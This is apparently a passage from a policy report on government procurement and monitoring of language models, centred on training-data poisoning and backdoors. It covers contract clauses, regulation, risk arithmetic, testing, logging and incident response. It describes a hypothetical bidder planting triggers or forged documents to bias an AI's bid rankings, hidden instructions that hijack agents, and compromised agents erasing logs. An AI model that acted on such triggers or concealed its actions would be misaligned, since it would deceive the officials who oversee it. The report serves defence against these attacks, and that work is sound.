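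The clause applies only if the government is buying a product in which a language model is a "material feature" and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. This includes a chatbot that ranks bids, but normally not a contractor's use of a model for its own office work. The clause also covers document and productivity tools with a built-in language model, whereas the June draft exempted models embedded in common products such as word processors. That extension is useful because an instruction hidden in a bid can reach an assistant inside a word processor as easily as it can reach a chatbot.

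**Use of government data.** The government owns what it submits and what the model produces. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) explains that contractors may not use this material to train or improve models for other customers without express authorization. They must also keep it separate from other customers' data and generally hold it on agreed premises or FedRAMP-authorized services. These terms mainly protect confidentiality, but the training ban also blocks one way of poisoning a model. Once an official submits Alder's bid to the model, the bid becomes government data, so the contractor may not use its covering letter to train a later version for general sale. The ban doesn't apply to the same words if Alder posts them on a review site.

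When a contract ends, the contractor must permanently delete the government's data, along with fine-tuned weights, search indexes and backups, unless the contracting officer directs otherwise in writing. An agency that suspects a planted behaviour should have the officer promptly issue a written order to keep this material, because the fine-tuned weights may be the best evidence it has.

**Supplier vetting.** The contractor must use best efforts to vet its AI subcontractors. It must also pass the clause's terms on to those that design, develop, deploy or operate the model, but only if they handle government data. Will reports that Bruce Andrews of Nvidia had argued for this limit in the summer, writing that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

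This rule is sensible for privacy, but it leaves out many of the suppliers who could introduce poison, because poison usually enters a model before any agency has used it. A firm that rates answers or collects web pages for the developer may never see government data, and so would not have to accept the clause's terms. According to Legal 500, the prime contractor remains responsible even when it does not control the underlying model. That gives the contractor a reason to ask the developer about these earlier suppliers.

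Contractors must, as far as they can, use systems that are developed, managed and operated in the United States and protected from foreign government control. They must also disclose, after due diligence, whether anyone modified or configured the model at a foreign government's request or to meet its requirements. This disclosure might reveal censorship that a supplier knowingly built in, but not poisoning that the supplier didn't know about. An American-owned developer may still train its model on Pravda's articles if it uses Common Crawl.

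The contractor does not have to pass on the foreign-control terms for a "Fully Open Model", whose developer publishes its code and training data as well as its weights. This exception does not cover an "Open-Weight Model", whose developer publishes only the weights. The distinction is reasonable where poisoning is the concern, since anyone can search public training data for a suspicious phrase. But the clause only requires the data to be available, so someone still has to inspect them.

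The government may run automated assessments of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and "other factors determined by the Government". The last phrase is broad enough to include false documents, hijacking and suspected triggers. The June draft would have allowed unannounced tests against undisclosed benchmarks, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). Such tests would have had the same advantage as CAISI's private benchmarks.

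A right to assess a model may not include a right to its weights. An agency that wants a government laboratory to run Microsoft's scanner or inspect the model's internal activity should negotiate access to the weights before signing the contract.

**Notice of changes.** A contractor has seven calendar days to report a material change that increases biased output, weakens safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, or makes the model less truthful or less capable. It must give 30 days' written notice before adding or replacing a model. The 30-day duty is more useful against poisoning because a contractor will know that it has replaced a model, but may not notice that a retrained model contains a backdoor, since the model would perform normally on ordinary tests. The notice also gives the agency time to repeat its own tests.

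Contractors must also report, within 72 hours of discovery, any security incident that affects the model and may affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of government data. A working backdoor arguably qualifies because it may corrupt the model's outputs, which are government data. A contractor could read the duty more narrowly, but an agency can avoid that dispute by stating in its order that poisoned training data and confirmed triggers count as incidents.

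**Suspension.** Under the final wording, the government may suspend use of the model at any time. An agency can therefore stop using a model on suspicion, during an investigation, without first proving what was planted or who planted it. The June draft allowed suspension "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed", which might have led to arguments over whether there was a performance issue.

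If the government terminates an order because the contractor is at fault, the contractor is liable for the cost of decommissioning the system, up to 25 per cent of the order's value ($500,000 on a $2 million order). This liability does not entitle the agency to compensation for a bad purchase that the model recommended.

MeriTalk reports that another provision requires the contractor to make a summary of the recorded steps available, including through an audit trail, when a system uses retrieval or takes several steps. If Alder's laptops suddenly rise in the ranking, the official could use that trail to check whether the software had retrieved a forged letter about a competitor and, if so, correct the document store without waiting for the developer to examine the weights.

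### Training data in the clause and its drafts

The clause does not appear to require a test for poisoning or a record of where a model's training data came from. Its definition of a fully open model refers to published training data, but the definition only determines who qualifies for an exception. A contractor could therefore meet every duty described above with a model whose training data nobody had checked for poisoning.

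The March draft was stricter on this point. It would have required contractors to disclose training methods and system limitations, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs* (2026). A description of training methods is not a provenance record, but an agency could have used it to decide which kinds of records to request.

The March draft was also broad. It applied to every kind of AI system and, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), banned components "manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities". Modern models depend on open software and datasets from many countries, so few products could have complied. The June draft covered only language models and replaced the ban with a preference for American systems. It also added a limit on liability and gave contractors written notice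 and a chance to fix a fault before termination, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

The June draft prohibited contractors from introducing partisan or ideological bias through training data, fine-tuning, retrieval or system prompts. GSA dropped that prohibition in September and now asks for reasonable efforts to make the model accurate and objective. The change removed little protection against poisoning, because the prohibition covered bias introduced by the contractor, not material planted by outsiders.

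Industry groups argued throughout that GSA was asking for too much. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), whose members sell commercial products to the government, warned that unnecessary burdens could drive companies out of the market and leave the government less secure. This argument has some merit, because an agency with only one available supplier has no second model to use for comparison or to switch to if the first proves to be poisoned. But it is an argument against expensive requirements that reveal little, and a developer that has already tested its filters with imitation attacks could share the results at little cost.

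The Professional Services Council, which represents government contractors, welcomed the June draft's narrower licence and more risk-based approach to foreign ownership, but called the duties on developers of open-weight models unworkable (PSC, 2026). That criticism is fair, since someone who publishes weights for anyone to download may have no contract with the company that uses them. The final clause largely removes the problem by exempting suppliers that do not handle government data, but it also means losing contact with the people who know most about the training.

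BSA, a trade group for software companies, asked GSA to exclude retrieval mechanisms and knowledge bases from the clause. That would have weakened the clause where a purchasing office is most exposed, because a bidder can get a false document into a knowledge base far more easily than it can influence a model's weights.

The companies also disliked that the clause overrides their standard commercial terms, but GSA kept that rule in the final version. The rule could matter for security testing, because terms of service that forbid attempts to bypass a vendor's safeguards cannot prevent an assessment that the clause allows.

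Civil liberties groups worried instead about political misuse. In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation says she supports testing for bias but does not know what "unsolicited ideological content" means, and fears that officials could use the phrase to reject vendors they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final version would do much less harm, but that an administration could still interpret its accuracy requirement broadly to advance a political agenda. Their concern also applies to tests for planted propaganda. Unless an assessor decides in advance which answers are false and on what evidence, a finding of "manipulation" may mean only that the model's answers differed from the government's position.

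### Memoranda, defence law and the European duty

White House purchasing policy gives agencies more freedom to ask about training than the GSA clause does, but it doesn't make poisoning a standard question. The Office of Management and Budget issued two memoranda in April 2025. M-25-21 requires testing before deployment, an impact assessment and human oversight for "high-impact" uses, broadly those that significantly affect people's rights or safety. M-25-22 covers purchases, including data rights, dependence on a single vendor and a preference for American products. Ranking laptop bids probably wouldn't count as high-impact, so the office might have to decide for itself how much testing to do.

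A third memorandum, M-26-04 of December 2025, carries out Executive Order 14319, President Trump's order on "unbiased AI principles". Agencies have to obtain documentation from vendors, such as a model card, which describes a model's purpose, training and limitations. The order directs the government to avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to disclose model weights, which the best backdoor scanners need. "Where practicable" leaves room for an agency with a serious security reason to require disclosure. A laboratory can also examine weights under controlled access without the developer disclosing them to the purchasing office.

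Defence law deals with poisoning more directly. Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it buys, which must address data poisoning as a supply-chain risk. This gives the department a legal basis for demanding evidence from developers, but the protection will depend on the evidence the framework requires. Developers could meet a requirement to "manage" poisoning risk by writing another policy document, but reporting how many of 1,000 imitation attacks got past a filter would give buyers a figure they could compare.

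Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act also mentions data poisoning. It requires providers of high-risk systems to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate training data or the pre-trained components they build on. This duty would have applied to many such systems from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed the high-risk duties, according to The National Law Review. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The list does not include ranking suppliers' bids, so a European purchasing office could buy Alder's hypothetical favourite model without the protection of Article 15 even after 2027.

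### Estimating the risk of a particular use

With no rule that settles the question, an agency still has to choose. A simple calculation can help, even though nobody can say how likely it is that a given commercial model has a backdoor:

expected loss = chance of a backdoor × chance its trigger arrives × chance nobody catches the result × harm

Each chance assumes that the preceding events have happened, and all the figures should cover the same period, such as a year. Suppose an agency considers one model for two jobs. In the first, the model summarizes internal memos for officials who have the originals. In the second, it works as an agent with write access, reading bids and changing the agency's orders. The figures in the table are invented.

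| Use | Backdoor exists | Trigger arrives | Nobody catches the result | Combined chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizer | 1% | 10% | 20% | 0.02% |
| Agent with write access | 1% | 50% | 80% | 0.4% |
| Agent whose changes a person approves | 1% | 50% | 10% | 0.05% |

The unrestricted agent is 20 times as risky as the summarizer, before the agency considers how much harm each could do. If the chance of a backdoor is b, the ratio is (b × 50% × 80%) / (b × 10% × 20%), and b cancels, so the ratio would still be 20 if b were 0.01 per cent or 10 per cent instead of 1 per cent. The agency can therefore decide where to concentrate its controls even if it cannot reliably detect backdoors.

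Differences in harm usually widen the gap in risk between the two jobs. If a bad summary costs $10,000 to correct and a bad order from the agent costs $1 million, the expected losses are $2 and $4,000 a year. The agent is then 2,000 times as risky, even though both jobs use the same model weights.

The chance of a backdoor, b, matters again when the agency asks whether a control is worth its cost. If a person must approve each change, the chance that nobody catches the result falls from 80 to 10 per cent, which saves b × 50% × 70% × $1 million, or $350,000 × b, a year. If approvals take $20,000 of staff time a year, they pay for themselves on backdoors alone only when b is above about 5.7 per cent. The agency therefore only needs to judge whether b is above or below that figure.

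At 1 per cent, approvals would save only $3,500, which seems too little to justify them on its own. But they also catch honest mistakes and hijacking. If tests suggest a 10 per cent chance each year that a hidden instruction in a bid will change an order, approvals would save another 10% × 70% × $1 million, or $70,000. They would then be worth buying whatever the agency believes about backdoors.

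An agency can measure some of these inputs. To estimate how often officials miss a bad result, it can secretly alter 50 summaries and count how many the officials question. If they question 40, the miss rate is 20 per cent. The alterations should resemble what an attacker would want, because an official who spots a payment to an unknown account may still miss a slightly generous description of Alder. If the person who planted the backdoor can also submit a bid, the agency should not use random documents to estimate how likely the trigger is to appear. That person can put the trigger in the bid, so the chance may be close to 100 per cent.

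Laboratory tests can lower the first factor, but only for backdoors they can find. The hypothetical laboratory described earlier found 18 of 20 fixed-reply backdoors but only 4 of 20 that shifted a ranking. If the agency starts with a 1 per cent suspicion of each type and the laboratory finds nothing, its suspicion should fall to about 0.1 per cent for a fixed reply but only to about 0.8 per cent for a shifted ranking. For the purchasing office, human approval reduces the risk far more than the clean laboratory result does.

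The unknown chance of a backdoor cancels out only when the agency compares two uses of the same model. If it compares two models for the same use, the other factors may be roughly equal, leaving only that unknown chance to distinguish them. A poor score for sensitivity in use is still helpful, because the agency can replace the first two factors in the calculation with the measured chance that the model follows a false document.

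### From a finding to a decision

An agency should normally refuse a model, or suspend it if it is already in use, when a reproducible trigger changes its rankings. The chance that this version contains a backdoor is now 100 per cent, and anyone who knows the trigger can use it. With the table's other figures unchanged, the unrestricted agent would have a 40 per cent chance of an uncaught failure and an expected loss of $400,000 a year. Blocking only the known phrase would leave in place any other triggers the attacker had planted. The developer would have to explain where the behaviour came from and supply a retrained model before the agency reconsidered.

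An agency can also be right to refuse a model when testing has found no trigger. If an AI agent can cause severe and irreversible harm faster than a person can intervene, any later check will come too late. An agency that cannot bound that risk should use another method for the job.

Many findings justify restricting a model's use rather than rejecting it. A model that too readily accepts forged letters may still summarize verified delivery records well, so the purchasing office could restrict it to those records and have a person do the ranking. A model that becomes unsafe without instructions or filters, as GSA's team reported of Grok 4, may be acceptable with those safeguards in place if the agency has tested that configuration. The approval should name the configuration, or an integrator may remove a filter without realizing that the decision depended on it.

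Missing records require more judgement because they are not evidence of poisoning. For a low-harm use, the agency could accept the gap. For a consequential use, it could require either the records or controls that would still work if the model had a backdoor. For example, extracting prices and delivery dates into a fixed form lowers the chance that a trigger reaches the model, and read-only access prevents many of the harmful actions an agent could take. If the vendor will not supply the records and the agency cannot afford the controls, the agency should buy a different product.

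Outright approval is reasonable when a mistake would do little harm and people could easily spot and reverse it. The approval should cover one version of the model for one use. For example, an office that approved a model to write summaries has not assessed the risk of later letting it place orders.

### Exclusion without a test result

Governments sometimes exclude a supplier because of who controls it, whatever the tests show. The case for doing so is stronger for backdoors than for most faults. Tests cannot rule out a well-hidden backdoor, so an agency has to use other evidence to judge how likely one is. Control of the developer is relevant evidence, because a hostile government that can give a developer orders has both the access and a motive to plant a backdoor. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 accordingly directs the Pentagon to keep AI from the Chinese developer DeepSeek off its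 systems.

Excluding a supplier because of who controls it is a precaution and does not show that its model is poisoned. It also does not protect against an outsider who plants pages on the open web, where American developers also collect their data. Running downloaded weights on an agency's own servers would keep its documents from reaching a foreign company but would not remove any planted behaviour. Exclusion therefore makes most sense for sensitive work, where a deliberate backdoor could do so much harm that even a small chance of one matters.

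The Pentagon's 2026 action against Anthropic grew instead out of the contract dispute over "all lawful purposes", in which Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. When talks failed at the end of February, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using the company's products and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. GSA released its March draft clause soon after what Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) calls the government's "very public breakup" with the company. That draft would have given the government a licence to use AI systems for any lawful purpose.

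One of the laws involved, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert it. A backdoor planted through training data fits that definition. But the public dispute with Anthropic was about contract terms. Officials did not present a test showing that Claude contained a backdoor, and the NSA's 2024 review reportedly found security concerns with Grok that it did not find with Claude.

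The government argued that it could not depend on a supplier that might restrict or alter its model during a military operation. This is a real concern with any model its developer can update or switch off remotely. Anthropic replied that it could not interfere with Claude once the military was running it on classified systems, that Congress had written the law to deal with sabotage by adversaries, and that the government was punishing the company for its public position on AI safety. If remote alteration was the main fear, the Pentagon could have required a fixed copy of the weights on its own servers and checked its hash before each use. It could also have declined to renew the contract. A supply-chain designation goes further because it can prevent other defence contractors from using the product in their Pentagon work.

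The courts gave different interim answers. On 26 March 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures after finding that Anthropic was likely to succeed in its claim of unlawful retaliation. On 8 April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation under a separate procurement law while it considered the company's challenge. Later orders may have replaced these rulings, so an agency that wants to buy Claude, or to stop a contractor from using it, has to check which orders are in force when it decides.

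## Monitoring a model after it has been accepted

An approval that covers one version of a model for one use expires when either changes. The vendor may replace the model or edit its standing instructions overnight. The agency may fine-tune the model, connect a new store of documents or let it send email. After some changes, the agency has to repeat only part of the assessment.

| Change | Meanings of susceptibility it reopens | What to repeat |
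|---|---|---|
| The vendor replaces the model | All four | The whole test set, including suspected triggers, and the request for training-data records |
| The vendor changes instructions or filters | Sensitivity in use | Tests with forged documents, hidden instructions and stated preferences |
| The agency fine-tunes the model | All four, with exposure limited to the new training records | A check on who supplied the records, a trial with planted examples, then the whole test set |
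| The agency connects new documents | Sensitivity in use, and an existing backdoor if the documents could carry its trigger | Tests with false documents and true corrections in the new format, and with suspected triggers |
| Users give the model new tools | Sensitivity in use, and an existing backdoor that could now do more harm | Hijacking tests that involve the new tool, and a review of permissions |

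When the vendor changes only the instructions or filters, the weights stay the same, so an earlier search of them for a backdoor is still valid. But the model may handle its input quite differently. Grok's praise of Hitler in July 2025 apparently followed a change of this kind. A new filter can also expose the model to a backdoor trigger by letting through an odd string that the old filter removed from bids.

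New tools are easy to overlook because they don't change the model itself. A chatbot with the download-and-run backdoor from the experiment by Hu's team, but no access to a command line, would only produce a strange line of text that an official would probably ignore. Once somebody connects that chatbot to a command line, the attacker may gain control of the computer.

Permissions can also grow without anyone noticing. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with CISA, the NSA and agencies in Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a hypothetical organisation that lets an agent approve purchases and write to vendors. To save trouble, the organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only at the start. An attacker takes over one of the agent's minor tools and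 uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look normal because the agent has permission for everything it does.

The remedy is to give an agent only the access its current task needs and to withdraw it when the task ends. Jennifer Franks, GAO's director of information technology and cybersecurity, gives similar advice in a webinar that MeriTalk reported on. The allied agencies add that people, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. They also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which is hard to reconcile with their detailed advice on controlling high-impact actions. An agency that followed the stricter advice would not let an agent change its orders at all.

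### The version record and the private test set

Monitoring starts with a record of exactly what the agency accepted, including the model's version, standing instructions, filters, retrieval settings, tools, and permissions. If the agency holds the weights, it can record their hash and check it before each use. If the vendor hosts the model, the agency can ask for a dated version that the vendor promises not to alter. If the vendor refuses, the agency could send the same 50 questions every day and look for a sudden shift in the answers. Such a small sample would not reveal what had changed, but a shift could be a reason to run the full test.

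*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published as NIST AI 800-4, is CAISI's survey of current practice, based on three workshops held in 2025 and on 87 papers. It covers six kinds of monitoring: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service stays available, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the rules, and how it affects society more widely. It describes problems but does not set out a procedure, and practitioners at the workshops repeatedly asked for more guidance. It does not list poisoning, and the only barrier it lists specifically for security monitoring is that a model may behave differently when it detects that someone is watching.

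The next step is to build a test set, which several of the problems in the catalogue make harder. Organisations often lack reliable correct answers to compare a model's output with, and workshop participants asked whether anyone had established a performance baseline before monitoring began. A purchasing office is better placed than most because it has old competitions for which it now knows the prices, the delivery dates and whether the laptops arrived. It can turn these into test prompts, then add forged letters, true corrections, hidden instructions and phrases that its regular suppliers use.

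The agency should keep its test set private, but it can only partly do this with a hosted model, because every test prompt passes through the vendor's servers. Although the GSA clause forbids the contractor from training on such material without permission, the agency should still hold back some prompts to use after a major change.

### What a before-and-after test can detect

Suppose the accepted version fails on 2 per cent of prompts and an update raises the true rate to 4 per cent. With 1,000 prompts in each run, the agency should expect about 20 failures before the update and 40 after it, but chance affects both counts. If the rate had been 3 per cent throughout, the difference between the runs would have a standard error of √(2 × 0.03 × 0.97 / 1,000), or about 0.76 percentage points. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, the agency counts a difference as real only if it exceeds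 1.96 standard errors, which is about 1.5 percentage points, or 15 failures.

The chance that a true rise of 2 points exceeds this threshold is:

chance of detection ≈ Φ((2.0 − 1.5) / 0.76) ≈ 75 per cent

Here Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. The agency would therefore miss a doubling of the failure rate about one time in four. The agency would need about 1,530 prompts in each run to detect a doubling 90 per cent of the time.

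It can do better with the same 1,000 prompts by comparing the results prompt by prompt. The formula above treats the two runs as unrelated samples, but the new version will usually pass the prompts that the old one passed. Suppose that after the update, 25 prompts that used to pass now fail and 5 that used to fail now pass, which is still a net rise of 20 failures. A test using only the 30 changed results would detect a shift of this size about 95 per cent of the time. The choice of statistical method can therefore matter as much as the number of prompts. NIST makes a related argument in another publication, AI 800-3, which urges evaluators to state explicitly the statistical model behind their results.

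None of this helps detect a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the test set, because the backdoor would cause no failures whether the agency ran 1,000 prompts or a million.

Frequent testing brings false alarms. If the vendor updates the model every month but its behaviour doesn't change, 12 independent comparisons at the 5 per cent significance level have a 46 per cent chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of producing at least one significant difference. The agency should repeat the test on fresh prompts before acting on a surprising result, unless the possible harm is serious enough to justify suspending the model at once.

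An agency can miss a gradual decline if it compares each version only with the one before. If the failure rate rises from 2 to 4 per cent in four steps of half a percentage point, each comparison has only about a 10 per cent chance of detecting that step. The agency should therefore also compare each new version with the one it first accepted.

Rao and colleagues leave open how often to retest, and whether to do so on a schedule or in response to events. A purchasing office could sensibly retest after every change in the table and also on a fixed date, because attackers' methods improve even when the model stays the same.

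### Logs, independent checks and a way back

Logs of the model's use can include inputs that the test set left out. For each request, the agency should record the model version, the full input, the passages the software retrieved, the output and any action that followed. It should save the text of the passages, not just links to them, because somebody may later edit or delete the source documents.

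An analyst can search these records for rare inputs that coincide with odd outputs. Suppose a department has logged 5,000 comparisons that included a bid from Alder, and Alder came first in 30 per cent of them. A certain phrase appears in 12 of Alder's bids, and 11 of those came first. If the phrase made no difference, the chance of 11 or more wins would be about 1 in 65,000.

This pattern could be a coincidence, depending on how the analyst found the phrase. Software that checked 100,000 equally rare phrases would find one or two such patterns by chance. The agency can still test this phrase by running the same bids with and without it, which is far easier than guessing a trigger from nothing. But analysts can find a trigger in the log only after it has appeared several times, and by then Alder may have won several contracts.

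A compromised agent could try to erase evidence of what it did. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents have no write access to logs, and that a person review any request to delete them. They also want logs to show which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved.

Keeping detailed logs has considerable drawbacks. Agents produce long chains of intermediate steps, many of them repetitive, and when a system runs across several services, each may keep only a partial log. The logs would also gather bidders' confidential prices and employees' questions in one place, which makes them a target. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that activity logs may contain personal data that an organisation cannot legally share without consent. An agency can reduce these risks by restricting access and deleting the full text after a set period, but deleting it too soon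 could destroy evidence of a backdoor that activates once a year.

Staff cannot review every request. If an agency handles 2,000 requests a working day and each takes three minutes to review, reviewing them all would take 100 hours a day. Reviewing a random 2 per cent would take two hours. But if a trigger appears in one request in 100,000, it will arrive about every 50 working days, and the sample will include it on average once every 2,500 working days, or about ten years. Reviewers would do better to start with large orders, sudden changes in ranking and answers that conflict with other records.

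Those other records have to be independent of the model. The allied guidance recommends confirming the critical parts of an output against several sources, and also suggests having redundant agents check one another. Checking against several sources protects better against poisoning, because two agents that run on the same weights share any backdoor, and two that search the same document store can both rely on the same forged letter. Checking the letter against a delivery database that neither the model nor the bidders can edit would expose the forgery.

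The agency also needs a way to stop the model and carry on working without it. The contract may let the agency suspend use at any time, but that right helps little if nobody remembers how to rank bids by hand. Staff should practise switching to manual ranking and know who can order the switch. Further advice from the Australian Signals Directorate (July 2026) includes mechanisms to interrupt or halt agents where necessary.

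Reverting to an earlier version of the model is quicker than going back to manual work, if the vendor still offers that version or the agency has kept the weights. Reverting helps if the latest update introduced the fault, but an older version could contain the same backdoor, so the agency should test the suspected trigger on it before relying on it.

### Responding to suspected poisoning

Participants in the NIST workshops were unsure what organisations planned to do after monitoring found an anomaly. The allied guidance tells organisations to write and test procedures for a compromised agent. It mentions data poisoning as a threat but gives no steps for dealing with a poisoned model, so an agency has to adapt its ordinary incident procedures.

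If the model can still cause harm, the agency should first suspend it or withdraw its permissions. Before anyone tries to repair the fault, the agency should preserve the evidence by copying the logs, the document store, the settings and, if it has them, the weights. If the vendor hosts the model, the agency should ask the vendor in writing to keep that exact version, because an update could remove the only model on which anyone can reproduce the problem.

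Next, the agency isolates the suspected source. It removes the document from the searchable store but keeps a copy, and does the same with the contributor's other material. If it suspects fine-tuning records, it stops all training on data from the contractor that supplied them.

Staff can replay the logged request several times on the preserved version, with and without the retrieved passages, to find out whether the fault lies in the weights or in retrieval. If the odd output persists without the passages, the possible causes are the weights, the standing instructions and the request itself. If it disappears, a retrieved passage may have misled the model with a false claim, or it may have contained the trigger for a backdoor in the model.

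Rewording the document helps staff tell these apart. A false claim that a competitor missed its deliveries should still influence the ranking after being paraphrased, whereas an exact-phrase trigger should stop working. Staff can also move the phrase into an unrelated document. If Alder still jumps to first place, the phrase is probably acting as a trigger or a hidden instruction, and its wording should usually show which. These tests are less decisive if the trigger is a subject or a writing style, because a paraphrase may preserve it.

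The model receives a retrieved document only as part of its context, so deleting a false document from the store, along with any copies and saved summaries, keeps it out of later requests. Decisions that relied on it remain wrong, however, so the agency has to use its logs to find every ranking for which the software retrieved the document.

Poisoned weights are different because the document has already done its work. In simplified form, each training step changes the weights as follows:

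θ_new = θ_old − η × gradient

Each training step subtracts from the model's weights an amount that depends on the learning rate and the documents in that step. Deleting a poisoned document from the developer's storage afterwards does not reverse this change, and every later step started from the altered weights. The developer has to return to a copy of the weights from before the poisoning and train again without the poisoned documents, or train against the planted behaviour and test whether that worked. Ordinary further training may leave a backdoor in place. An agency that poisoned its own copy by fine-tuning on bad records can repair it without the developer by returning to the model it originally received and fine-tuning again without those records.

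The agency should notify its security staff, the vendor and any integrator as soon as it has a credible suspicion, without waiting for proof. Other agencies that use the same version also need to know, and so may bidders who lost a competition in which the model helped rank the bids. It is less obvious which outside body should receive the report. One workshop participant asked where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to a conventional security flaw, and called the answer "Unclear still."

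The vendor's help may be essential. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without that access failed. A buyer is in much the same position as that team, although the exercise did not involve a commercial product.

Before restoring the service, the agency should test the repaired system with the full test set, the discovered trigger, variations on that trigger and the logged requests that went wrong. It can then return the model's permissions in stages. The model might first rank bids while officials rank them without seeing its results, and be used in decisions again only if its rankings agree well enough with theirs.

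### How far US agencies monitor their models

Public records suggest that many US agencies have not reached this stage even for the AI uses they consider most sensitive. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) required agencies to meet its minimum practices for high-impact AI by 3 April 2026 or stop using it. Those practices include ongoing monitoring for adverse effects. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85 per cent of the high-impact uses that agencies had already deployed lacked some of the required risk-management information.

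*The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a third-party register built from OMB's data for 2025, lists 445 high-impact systems. Agencies reported established monitoring for 40 of them and monitoring in progress for 87, but gave no monitoring status for the other 318, or 71 per cent. These figures measure disclosure better than practice, because agencies describe their own systems and may leave an entry blank even when a system is monitored. The 445 also include systems that are not yet in service.

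Some agencies improved their records around the deadline. According to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the Department of Veterans Affairs filled in nine compliance fields for each of its 90 deployed high-impact uses. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory listed the monitoring protocols as still in progress. The Department of Energy reclassified two Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory as not high-impact. The change may have been correct, but it exempted them from the requirements, including monitoring, even though they are the kind of commercial product that poisoning could affect.

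In a 2026 review of federal AI purchases, GAO described performance monitoring as a long-standing difficulty and reported concerns that vendors may train models on flawed data and that performance may decline over time. GAO separately found that the Small Business Administration had published none of the AI inventories required from 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*.

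The inventory is least informative about the models most relevant here. It leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, so it does not cover Grok on GenAI.mil. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) also has agencies consolidate their reporting of certain widely used commercial AI instead of listing each use. A purchasing office's chatbot could fall into that group. OMB could learn much more by asking each agency which version of a model it last tested, when it did so, and whether its staff now use that version.
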